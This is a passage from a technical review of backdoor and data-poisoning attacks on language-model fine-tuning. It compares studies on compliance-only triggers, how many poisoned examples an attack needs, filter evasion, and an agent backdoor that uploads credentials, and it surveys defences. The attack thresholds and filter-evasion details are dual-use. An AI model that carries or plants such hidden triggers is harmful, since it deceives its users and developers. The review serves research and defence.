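| InternLM3 8B | 0.0% | 71.7% | 4.2% | 80.8% |

The filter had reduced the earlier attacks' success rates with the trigger to 17% or less, but this attack still succeeded 69% to 87% of the time. Without the trigger, the models remained about as safe as models fine-tuned on clean data. The backdoor also didn't need refusal examples to stay hidden. When Kong and colleagues added some, the success rate with the trigger was 75% to 83% without the filter and 68% to 83% with it.

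On three of the models, the attack worked better after filtering. DuoGuard may have discarded some ordinary examples, which would raise the poisoning rate. But with only 120 questions, much of the difference could be chance.

Kong and colleagues also tried two simpler versions whose answers taught the model only to agree, and these mostly failed. In seven of the eight combinations of version and model, the success rate with the trigger was between 6% and 17%. The exception was GLM-4, which reached 58% with one version. The models typically agreed and then refused in the next sentence, a problem that the final design largely overcame.

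Kong and colleagues connect these reversals to shallow alignment, arguing that the model had learned to copy the agreement without the behaviour that should follow it. But the reversals also count against the simplest reading of Qi and colleagues' finding, that safety training affects only the first few words of an answer. If that were true, a model that had got past those words would have no particular tendency to refuse. These models could still refuse after agreeing, which fits the later evidence that some protection extends deeper into the answer.

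Results for the simpler versions also show that a keyword judge can be very misleading here. For one of them on GLM-4, the success rate with the trigger was 81% according to the keyword judge but 12.5% according to GPT-4o, presumably because some responses agreed to the request and then offered nothing useful. After filtering, the final design scored 93% to 100% with the keyword judge, well above the GPT-4o figures in the table.

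The attack also succeeded more often with longer triggers, although Kong and colleagues call the shortest one they tried reasonably effective. They found the main trigger by automated search, and random triggers did much worse, especially on GLM-4 and InternLM3. When they tried a trigger found this way on models without the backdoor, it produced some harmful answers, but fewer than the full attack, and many of Qwen2.5's responses were incoherent. The fine-tuning therefore contributed to the attack's success, but the 69% to 87% figure overstates its contribution.

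Kong and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, in four models, the largest of which has 9 billion parameters. They leave preference training and reasoning models to future work.

### Agreement as the whole answer

In *The 'Sure' Trap* (November 2025), Tan, Huang and Li also used answers that contain only agreement. Unlike Kong and colleagues, they kept harmful questions in the poisoned examples, and they included refusal examples. They used ordinary single words as triggers, and the choice of word had little effect on the success rate.

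They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then asked each model harmful questions that it had refused before fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged the responses. For the Llama models, they used 100 questions and took the median of three runs. The approximate rates below are for datasets with enough poisoned examples for the effect to level off. When the data included harmful questions, this took about 50 poisoned examples.

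| Model and data | Agreed, with trigger | Harmful answer, with trigger | Harmful answer, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models, harmful questions included | nearly 100% | up to 80% | mostly below 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful questions included | nearly 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmless questions only | nearly 100% | 20% | 5% |

The table separates two steps. If every harmful answer opens with agreement, then

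$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{trigger}) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{agree}, \text{trigger})$$

The first probability is close to 1 in every row, so the second accounts for nearly all the variation. After agreeing, the Llama models gave a harmful answer 60% to 80% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never did. With the smaller of two datasets, the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo safer, reducing harmful answers from about 15% of questions to almost none.

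Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo stops after agreeing because its safety training separates agreeing from providing content. A simpler possibility is that the model is imitating its training answers, which end after the agreement. Asking it harmless questions with the trigger would help distinguish the two explanations. If it stopped after agreeing to those too, it would probably be imitating the examples, and its silence on harmful questions would be little evidence about its safety. Poisoned examples with full harmful answers had worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, so the model was not immune to backdoors.

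The last row shows the results when Tan and colleagues removed all harmful questions. The trigger still produced agreement, but harmful answers on the 1B Llama model fell to about 20%, close to what Kong and colleagues got from agreement alone. This is probably because a model has no reason to refuse a harmless question, so examples built on such questions never teach it to agree where it would otherwise refuse. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because removing every harmful question also removed the refusal examples.

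### Claims to be first

Kong and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their backdoor attack is the first to rely solely on harmless data, but parts of the idea are older. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten examples that contained no toxic text, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After fine-tuning, when a fixed prompt accompanied the test questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to up to 87% of the questions and Llama 2 to up to 72%. Before fine-tuning, both models had a rate of 0% with the same system prompt.

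That prompt worked somewhat like a trigger, but Qi and colleagues did not present the result as a backdoor. Their main comparison used the prompt in every test, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models would have refused without the prompt. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) describes another forerunner, a 2024 attack in which Li, Yao and colleagues used harmless answers and no trigger to make a model more agreeable in general.

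Kong and colleagues' claim is correct if read narrowly. None of these earlier experiments both paired a trigger with entirely harmless questions and answers and measured what the model did without the trigger. But earlier experiments had already removed refusals using harmless data, and Cao and colleagues had planted a backdoor without harmful answers.

Tan and colleagues' claim to have introduced the "compliance-only" backdoor is hard to accept, because Cao and colleagues had reported both halves of the main result two years earlier. In that earlier work, Llama 2 went on to give harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo merely agreed. Tan and colleagues' clearer contributions are measuring agreement and harmful continuation separately and systematically varying the amount of poisoned data.

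### What a screen of the answers misses

A provider that checks only the answers for harmful text would find nothing to remove in either team's poisoned examples. A screen that checks the questions could still catch Tan and colleagues' data. It could spare the refusal examples by flagging only harmful questions whose answers are not refusals, even if the answer is a single polite word. Tan and colleagues assumed that content filters would be unlikely to flag their data, but did not report a test like the one Kong and colleagues ran with DuoGuard.

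If the questions are harmless too, a defender has to look for something other than harmful text. Yoon and colleagues compared ways of detecting five attacks that use harmless data to weaken refusals in general, including one of their own that works through preference training. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the examples. Five recent language models, asked to look for hidden malicious intent, flagged 98% to 100% of the examples from two attacks and 62% to 100% from a third. They flagged almost none from Yoon and colleagues' own attack, and none from the 2024 attack based on agreement, which is the closest of the five to the backdoors described here. None of the five attacks used a secret trigger, so the results don't show whether these models would detect one.

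Attacks that use harmless wording can still be detected. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues describe the data from one of the five attacks as indistinguishable from normal data to both automated and human reviewers, but the auditors' detection rates for that attack ranged from 62% to 100%. When Yoon and colleagues submitted the same data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for three GPT-4.1 models, the service blocked every job for violating its usage policies. They suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognise the pattern.

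## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack mainly as a share of the training data. If an attacker needs a fixed share, larger datasets are harder to poison. An attacker who needed to poison 1% of the data would need 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000, but 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000. Rando and Tramèr reasoned this way when they called poisoning 5% of a preference dataset probably impractical.

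In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the success of the backdoors they tested depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

### 250 documents in pre-training

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A backdoor for harmful answers would have been hard to measure at this stage, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway.

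They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. The team considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, roughly where the text became noticeably worse. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

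The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier pre-training study poisoned 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

### Harmful answers after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the attacks described so far. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned and refusal examples, and the rest were harmless instructions. They trained five models for most configurations, each with one pass over the data.

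The attack success rate with the trigger rose with the number of poisoned examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, it was nearly the same at every dataset size. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful questions that contained the trigger and none that lacked it, a clean accuracy of 100%. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so phrases resembling the trigger occasionally activated the backdoor. Clean and near-trigger accuracy also stayed high in the larger datasets.

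To summarise the Llama results, the team fitted a formula for the success rate with the trigger:

$$R_{\text{with}} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset. The table converts each number of poisoned examples into a poisoning rate and gives the success rate calculated from the formula.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total: poisoning rate / success | 10,000 in total: poisoning rate / success | 100,000 in total: poisoning rate / success |
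|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% / 19% | 0.1% / 11% | 0.01% / 7% |
| 20 | 2% / 61% | 0.2% / 55% | 0.02% / 49% |
| 30 | 3% / 80% | 0.3% / 78% | 0.03% / 76% |
| 50 | 5% / 86% | 0.5% / 86% | 0.05% / 85% |
| 100 | 10% / 86% | 1% / 86% | 0.1% / 86% |

The poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to how well an attack will work. At a rate of 1%, the attack has a success rate of 19% in the smallest dataset, which then contains 10 poisoned examples, and 86% in the middle one, which contains 100.

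Solving the formula for $k$ shows how little clean data helps the defender:

$$k = \frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\log n}{\log(0.86/R_{\text{with}})}\right)}{\log(1/0.86)}$$

For a success rate of 80%, this gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 32 in 10,000 and 34 in 100,000.

The formula is only a rough fit. It levels off at 86%, but the model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%. The team also fitted a formula for a backdoor that makes GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German. That formula reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples, whereas the team's description of the same experiments places the 80% point between 50 and 90. The formulas are more useful for showing that dataset size has only a weak effect than for predicting an exact threshold.

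On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples again predicted success for both the language-switching backdoor and the one that made the model answer harmful questions. The harmful-question backdoor needed more examples than it had on Llama. Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

The fine-tuning also made Llama worse at other tasks, but this would not have exposed the attack, because fine-tuning without poison made it worse too. On a set of easy science questions, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% in the poisoned model and to 50% in a model trained without poison. The poisoned model refused 39% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 29% for the model without poison and 6% for the original.

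### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

A simplified calculation suggests why the number matters. Suppose a developer trains for one pass over $n$ examples, of which $k$ are poisoned, in batches of $B$. Training takes $n/B$ steps, and on average a fraction $k/n$ of each batch is poisoned. If every poisoned example pushes the weights in the same direction $g$, and the learning rate is $\eta$, their total push is

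$$\frac{n}{B} \times \eta \times \frac{k}{n} \times g = \frac{\eta k}{B}\, g$$

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, because adding clean examples makes the poison a smaller part of each training step but also adds steps. This holds only if the clean examples don't undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Training on harmless instructions without the trigger does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

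The calculation also implies that an attacker should need fewer examples when the developer uses a higher learning rate. Souly and colleagues found this for the language-switching backdoor on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. This increase is smaller than the calculation predicts, but much larger than the effect of a hundredfold increase in clean data.

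### Thresholds in other experiments

Tan and colleagues found a similar threshold in their November 2025 experiments, in which the poisoned answers contained only agreement. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 250 and the size of the whole dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers to prompts with the trigger levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size. About 50 were also enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo agree, though it then gave no harmful answers. When the poisoned questions were harmless too, agreement became reliable only after about 150 poisoned examples.

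These results extend work from 2023, in which Wan and colleagues poisoned a model with 100 examples but didn't test how the result changed with the amount of clean data. Tan and colleagues tested this, but only over a tenfold range.

More complex behaviour can require many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to upload a user's credentials once the stated date reached a chosen year, while still doing the user's task. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

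Near that threshold, chance had a large effect. Four training runs with the same numbers of examples had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which models had learned the backdoor.

The clean examples did affect whether the behaviour stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 did. The clean examples contained the same kinds of request with an earlier date, so they served the same purpose as refusal examples in an attack on a chat model.

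*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that far fewer examples can be enough in some configurations. The researchers added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained 12 open models to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year when they wrote a particular kind of text. The average success rate across all 16 configurations per model was 38.8%, but 11 of the models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. Repeating the chosen word five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate.

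Sun and colleagues used no secret trigger, and their attack made models insert a word, which is easier than overcoming refusals. They also trained for six passes over the data, so the models processed poisoned examples 60 times, whereas Souly and Tan and their colleagues trained for one pass. Sun and colleagues used 10 poisoned examples in nearly all their experiments, so they didn't test whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training updated every weight. Ten examples could therefore pose a serious or minor threat, depending on how the developer trains the model.

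LoRA's settings also affect an attack's success. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a small classifier meant to detect malicious instructions in prompts. With 546 clean examples, average success rose from 31% at 15 poisoned examples to 94% at 24. At 25, it was 100% with the standard adapter but 53% with one whose matrices were half as large. A different trigger reached only 79%. Lelle kept the clean data fixed, so this experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data.

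### When more clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen3 8B model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise.

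Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model in which the planted trait could depend on either the trigger or the kind of task. In poisoned data the two always occur together, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that out. The strength of the backdoor in this model, from 0 to 1, is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{b}{n_p} + \dfrac{b}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

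where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $b$ represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $b$ is much larger. As clean data of the same kind grows, $L$ approaches $1/(1 + b/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This fits the finding that Qwen3 needed about 500 poisoned lists even when there were 100,000 clean ones.

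The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data for the effect to appear. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with Alpaca's general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Adding clean data also began to weaken the effect once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Unlike in this experiment, the poisoned examples in a backdoor that makes a chat model answer harmful questions usually show the planted behaviour openly, but the refusal examples serve the same purpose as the clean lists.

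The rule about the number of poisoned examples has at least one clear exception. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the share of poisoned data, not the number of examples, predicted the success of an attack that gives a model hidden preferences.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

If larger models need fewer examples to learn, a fixed number of poisoned examples might affect them more. The 2023 results on this were mixed, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called for more thorough tests at each stage of training. Later that year, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, tested 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, and the attacks poisoned 25 to 100 of them (0.5% to 2%).

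Larger models learned more from harmful question-answer pairs and from politically biased answers. The team scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1 and fitted a line to the increase in that score against the logarithm of model size. For harmful questions, the slope was 0.063 and statistically significant ($p = 0.001$). If the logarithm is natural, the score would increase by about 0.15 more in a model ten times as large.

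However, that experiment had no trigger. The only backdoor Bowen and colleagues tested made models write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. The slope for this backdoor was 0.024, and it was not statistically significant after five passes over the data ($p = 0.13$). On the other two tasks, Google's Gemma 2 models appeared to follow the opposite pattern, and larger versions learned less. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor became significant, but excluding those models after seeing the results makes this weaker evidence.

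Studies from 2026 also disagree about whether model size matters. Lelle found that an attack with five poisoned examples succeeded 58% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model and never on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of size across models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models were about as easy to poison as small ones, despite training on much more clean text. None of these experiments included a model as large as those leading companies now sell, so they can't show how many poisoned examples an attack on one would need.

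### Order, later training and access

Souly and colleagues mostly spread the poisoned examples evenly through the data, as ordinary shuffling would. When they put all of them at the start, training on the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. When they put the poisoned examples at the end, 100 worked well but smaller numbers often failed. Twenty were enough at the start but not at the end, and the team has no good explanation for this. Poisoned examples at the end were much less effective if the learning rate declined during training.

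Later training that directly opposed the planted behaviour weakened it faster. After the team fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 Turbo model on 100 German questions with English answers, the language-switching backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. A small number of examples can therefore plant a backdoor that does not last.

Souly et al. and Tan et al. both matched every poisoned example with a refusal example. An attacker who had to supply both kinds would need 100 examples to plant 50 poisoned ones, though a developer's own safety data might provide the refusals. Neither team tested what happens when refusals greatly outnumber poisoned examples, as they might in a large safety dataset.

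These experiments also tested only simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues left open whether attackers need more data to teach more complex ones, such as the commands that Hu and colleagues later taught agents in pre-training. The 750-example minimum in *SilentCall* suggests that they do for some complex behaviours.

All these thresholds count poisoned examples that reach the training run, not those an attacker submits. If a developer discarded 90% of poisoned submissions, an attacker would need to submit about 500 to get 50 through. For pre-training, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. They give no comparable figure for fine-tuning data and acknowledge that researchers have done less work on how practical it is to poison.

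## Screening the data and changing the training

A backdoor's success depends largely on how many poisoned examples reach the training run, so a filter that removes most of them can stop an attack even if it misses a few. Developers can also change the training so that poisoned examples that pass the filter have less effect.

### Choosing a threshold

A guardrail model usually reads a question together with its answer and estimates the probability that the text is harmful. Some guardrail models are classifiers that give a separate probability for each category of harm, such as violence or fraud. Others are language models that answer a yes-or-no question about the text, and the developer uses the probability of "yes" as the score. If $p_c(x, y)$ is the probability that question $x$ and answer $y$ fall into category $c$, the developer flags the example when

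$$\max_c \, p_c(x, y) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more poisoned examples but also flags more clean ones.

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 examples, 100 are poisoned. A filter that catches 95% of the poisoned examples and flags 2% of the clean ones would flag 95 poisoned examples and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. It would miss five poisoned examples, and only about 4.5% of the 2,093 it flagged would be poisoned.

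This low figure comes from how rare the poison is. If a share $p$ of the dataset is poisoned, and the filter flags a share $r$ of the poisoned examples and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

$$\text{poisoned share of flagged examples} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.001$, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1, so even a small $f$ produces far more false alarms than correct detections. The next table adds two other invented thresholds. Its last column gives a rough estimate of the attack's success rate, using the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. Without a filter, the estimate is 86%.

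| Threshold | Poisoned caught | Clean flagged | Total flagged | Poisoned left | Estimated attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 280 | 20 | 49% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 2,093 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 10,089 | 1 | under 0.1% |

In this example, the middle threshold is much better than the high one, and the low threshold adds little except false alarms. A developer who discards everything flagged at the middle threshold loses 2% of the clean data. Most of the lost data would probably be about subjects such as medicine and computer security, where harmless text can look dangerous.

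The developer could instead have people read the flagged examples. At one minute each, 2,093 examples take about 35 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for the whole dataset. If the 95 poisoned examples share an odd phrase, a reviewer may also notice it and search the rest of the data for the five that the filter missed.

The calculation assumes that a filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each poisoned example. In practice, one attacker's examples are likely to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Attackers can also write poisoned data that content filters fail to recognise. DuoGuard, for instance, removed most of the earlier attacks that Kong and colleagues tested but hardly affected their own attack.

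### Limiting what each token can teach

One defence that doesn't depend on recognising harmful text makes it hard for training to change how the model begins its answers, where most of its safety training takes effect. Qi and colleagues proposed this in 2024. They replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

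where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The effect is easier to see in the updates to the weights. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The new loss multiplies the token's ordinary update by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

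At the start of training, $\rho_t = 1$ and the update has its normal size. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it originally was, its update shrinks to 48% of normal in the first position, 2% in the next four, and 89% after that. The model can therefore still learn new content, but it can't easily learn to replace the opening of a refusal.

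They tested the method on the backdoor data from the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, with the same 330 questions and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model and training | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, standard loss | 7.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, constrained loss | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, before fine-tuning | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, standard loss | 2.0% | 82.3% |
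| Gemma 1.1 7B, constrained loss | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The constraint also worked against data that contained no harmful text but trained the model to be completely obedient. Harmful responses fell from about 80% to 8% on Llama and from 84% to 9% on Gemma.

The method had little effect on performance in ordinary tasks. The largest drop was on school mathematics problems, where Llama's accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. On the other two tasks, summarising dialogues and writing database queries, neither model's score dropped by more than 1.6 points. The constraint also limited accidental damage. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4% with the standard loss, but only to 3.2% with the constrained one.

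The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned, but must start from a trustworthy model and control the training. Qi and colleagues tested the constraint against existing attacks, so their results don't show how well it resists an attacker who knows about it.

They also tried to strengthen Llama 2 before anyone fine-tuned it, by training it on examples in which a refusal often followed the beginning of a harmful answer. This taught the model to stop partway. When they supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it harmfully 3% to 5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before this training. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break this protection.

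Harmful content sometimes begins after the first few words of an answer. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested data in which the harmful material was inside otherwise useful training examples. Its defence looks for harmful tokens wherever they occur by comparing the original aligned model with a copy that the defender has fine-tuned on harmful data until it stops refusing. The two models give similar probabilities to ordinary text, but the misaligned copy gives much higher probabilities to harmful text.

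For each token in the training data, the defender computes the probability $\pi_p$ from the aligned model and $\pi_n$ from the misaligned one. A control value then reduces the update when $\pi_n$ is much larger:

$$\eta = 1 - 4 \min\!\left(\frac{\pi_p}{\pi_p + \pi_n},\ \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With the settings that An and colleagues used, a token's update is about $(1-\eta)/2$ of its normal size. If the aligned and misaligned models both give the token a probability of 0.3, $\eta = -1$ and the update is its normal size. If the aligned model gives it 0.01 and the misaligned one 0.5, the update falls to about 4% of normal.

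An and colleagues compared this with the standard and constrained losses on a backdoor in which the ordinary task acted as the trigger. The table gives attack success rates when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, every rate was 1.8% or lower.

| Model and harmful test set | Standard loss | Constrained loss | Two reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, HEx-PHI | 85.5% | 67.6% | 26.3% |
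| Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails | 74.8% | 68.4% | 49.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HEx-PHI | 91.2% | 80.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, BeaverTails | 71.3% | 64.2% | 38.5% |

The two-model method was clearly better, but models trained with it still answered between a fifth and a half of the harmful questions. It worked much better against harmful fine-tuning without a trigger, reducing the HEx-PHI rate to between 2% and 4% on three models. In that test, An and colleagues measured 25.2% for the constrained loss on Llama 2, while Qi and colleagues had reported 4.6% in a very similar one. The constrained loss may therefore be sensitive to training details, even against the kind of attack it works best against.

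Usefulness again changed little. In tests where the hidden harmful material had no trigger, the models scored between 4.1 points below and 1.1 points above standard fine-tuning on mathematics and dialogue summaries. The defender must anticipate the kinds of harm an attacker might include, because the misaligned copy needs to have learned them. An and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may fail for harms outside that copy's training data, and that the second model requires some extra computation. They designed this difficult data themselves but did not report testing an attacker who tailored it to the two-model comparison. All their attacks also contained harmful answers. The two reference models would differ less on poisoned examples that only teach agreement.

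### A secret trigger for refusals

The provider of a fine-tuning service can also plant a trigger of its own. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense in which the provider adds a few refusal examples to the customer's dataset, each starting with the same secret prompt. The model learns to associate this prompt with refusing harmful requests. After training, the provider adds the prompt to the start of every conversation, hidden from the customer.

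Any harmful answers in the customer's data lack the secret prompt, so they make the prompt a better clue to when the model should refuse, just as refusal examples make an attacker's trigger a better clue to when the model should answer. Wang and colleagues used 150 random tokens as the prompt, so that users couldn't guess it and train against it. Shorter prompts worked less well.

They fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful question-answer pairs and added only 11 refusal examples. The table shows the share of harmful questions that each model answered, according to a keyword judge.

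| Training data | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful pairs | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 100 harmful pairs, 11 plain refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 100 harmful pairs, 11 refusals with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Further tests on Llama confirmed that the model had learned the association. When Wang and colleagues left out the secret prompt, the same protected model answered 26.2% of the harmful questions. Adding the prompt to the model trained on plain refusals had almost no effect, and that model answered 33.1%.

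The choice of refusal examples also mattered. The main result used one question from each of the 11 harm categories in the test benchmark. With questions chosen at random, the rate was 7.6%, and with questions written by a language model it was 20.7%. A provider who can't predict what an attacker will ask about should expect results closer to these.

The defence had little effect on the models' other abilities, though it couldn't undo the damage that the harmful fine-tuning did to them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 82.5% to 69.8% after the attack, and was 69.2% with the defence. When Wang and colleagues mixed the harmful pairs with 1,000 useful examples, the defence lowered Llama's scores from 0.48 to 0.46 for summarising dialogues and from 0.95 to 0.91 for writing database queries. The defence also adds 150 tokens to every conversation.

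The provider doesn't need to identify the poisoned examples, but must keep the prompt secret and control how people use the model, so this defense doesn't work for models that others can download. In the main experiments, the attacker didn't use a secret trigger. In a real backdoor attack, the input would contain both the attacker's trigger and the provider's prompt. The training data doesn't include that combination, and these results don't show which would have more effect. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the defense against users who try to discover the secret prompt.

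### Merging the attacker's trigger with known ones

A defender can also plant several backdoors and then remove them. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, published in January 2026, San Kim and Gary Geunbae Lee based a defence on the idea that a model may come to treat all its triggers as one kind of signal. If so, training it to ignore the defender's triggers should also make it ignore the attacker's.

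The method has two stages. In the first, the defender replaces 4% of a possibly poisoned dataset with examples containing four triggers of the defender's choice, each paired with a different string of random words, and trains the model on everything. In the second, the defender fine-tunes the model on 128 examples that a person can check by hand, using the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)\right]$$

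Here $\mathrm{CE}(x,y)$ is the ordinary loss on a clean instruction $x$ with answer $y$, $x_d$ is the same instruction with one of the defender's triggers, $y_d$ is that trigger's string of random words, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The second term trains the model to give the normal answer rather than the random words when a defensive trigger is present. The attacker's trigger doesn't appear in this stage.

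To test whether the triggers had merged, Kim and Lee measured how each one shifted the activations in Llama 2's last layer after the first stage. They calculated how much of the defender's shift lay along the two main directions of the attacker's shift, then repeated the calculation with the triggers swapped. The average overlap was 25% for one kind of backdoor and 37% for the other, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. This supports merging, but only partial merging, since most of each shift remained separate.

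The attacks poisoned 20% of Alpaca, using four kinds of trigger to make the model either insult the user or refuse harmless requests. Across Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, the 16 backdoors had success rates of 36% to 96% in models trained without a defence. Kim and Lee measured success rates of at most 3.7% with both stages of the defence. Simply fine-tuning the poisoned models on the 128 clean examples left ten of the 16 backdoors with success rates of 69% or more.

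The models lost more usefulness here than with the other methods. A Qwen3 8B model trained on clean data followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly. The defended models scored 77% to 81% in seven of eight cases and 89% in the eighth. The poison caused part of this loss, since most of the undefended models also scored well below 90%.

The defense depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On Qwen3 1.7B, two or four triggers reduced the success rate of every insulting backdoor to 1.8% or less. With one, a backdoor triggered by sentence structure still succeeded 99.1% of the time. With six, the four backdoors succeeded 39% to 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to give a special response to anything unusual. They found the best number by testing the attacker's triggers, which a real defender wouldn't know.

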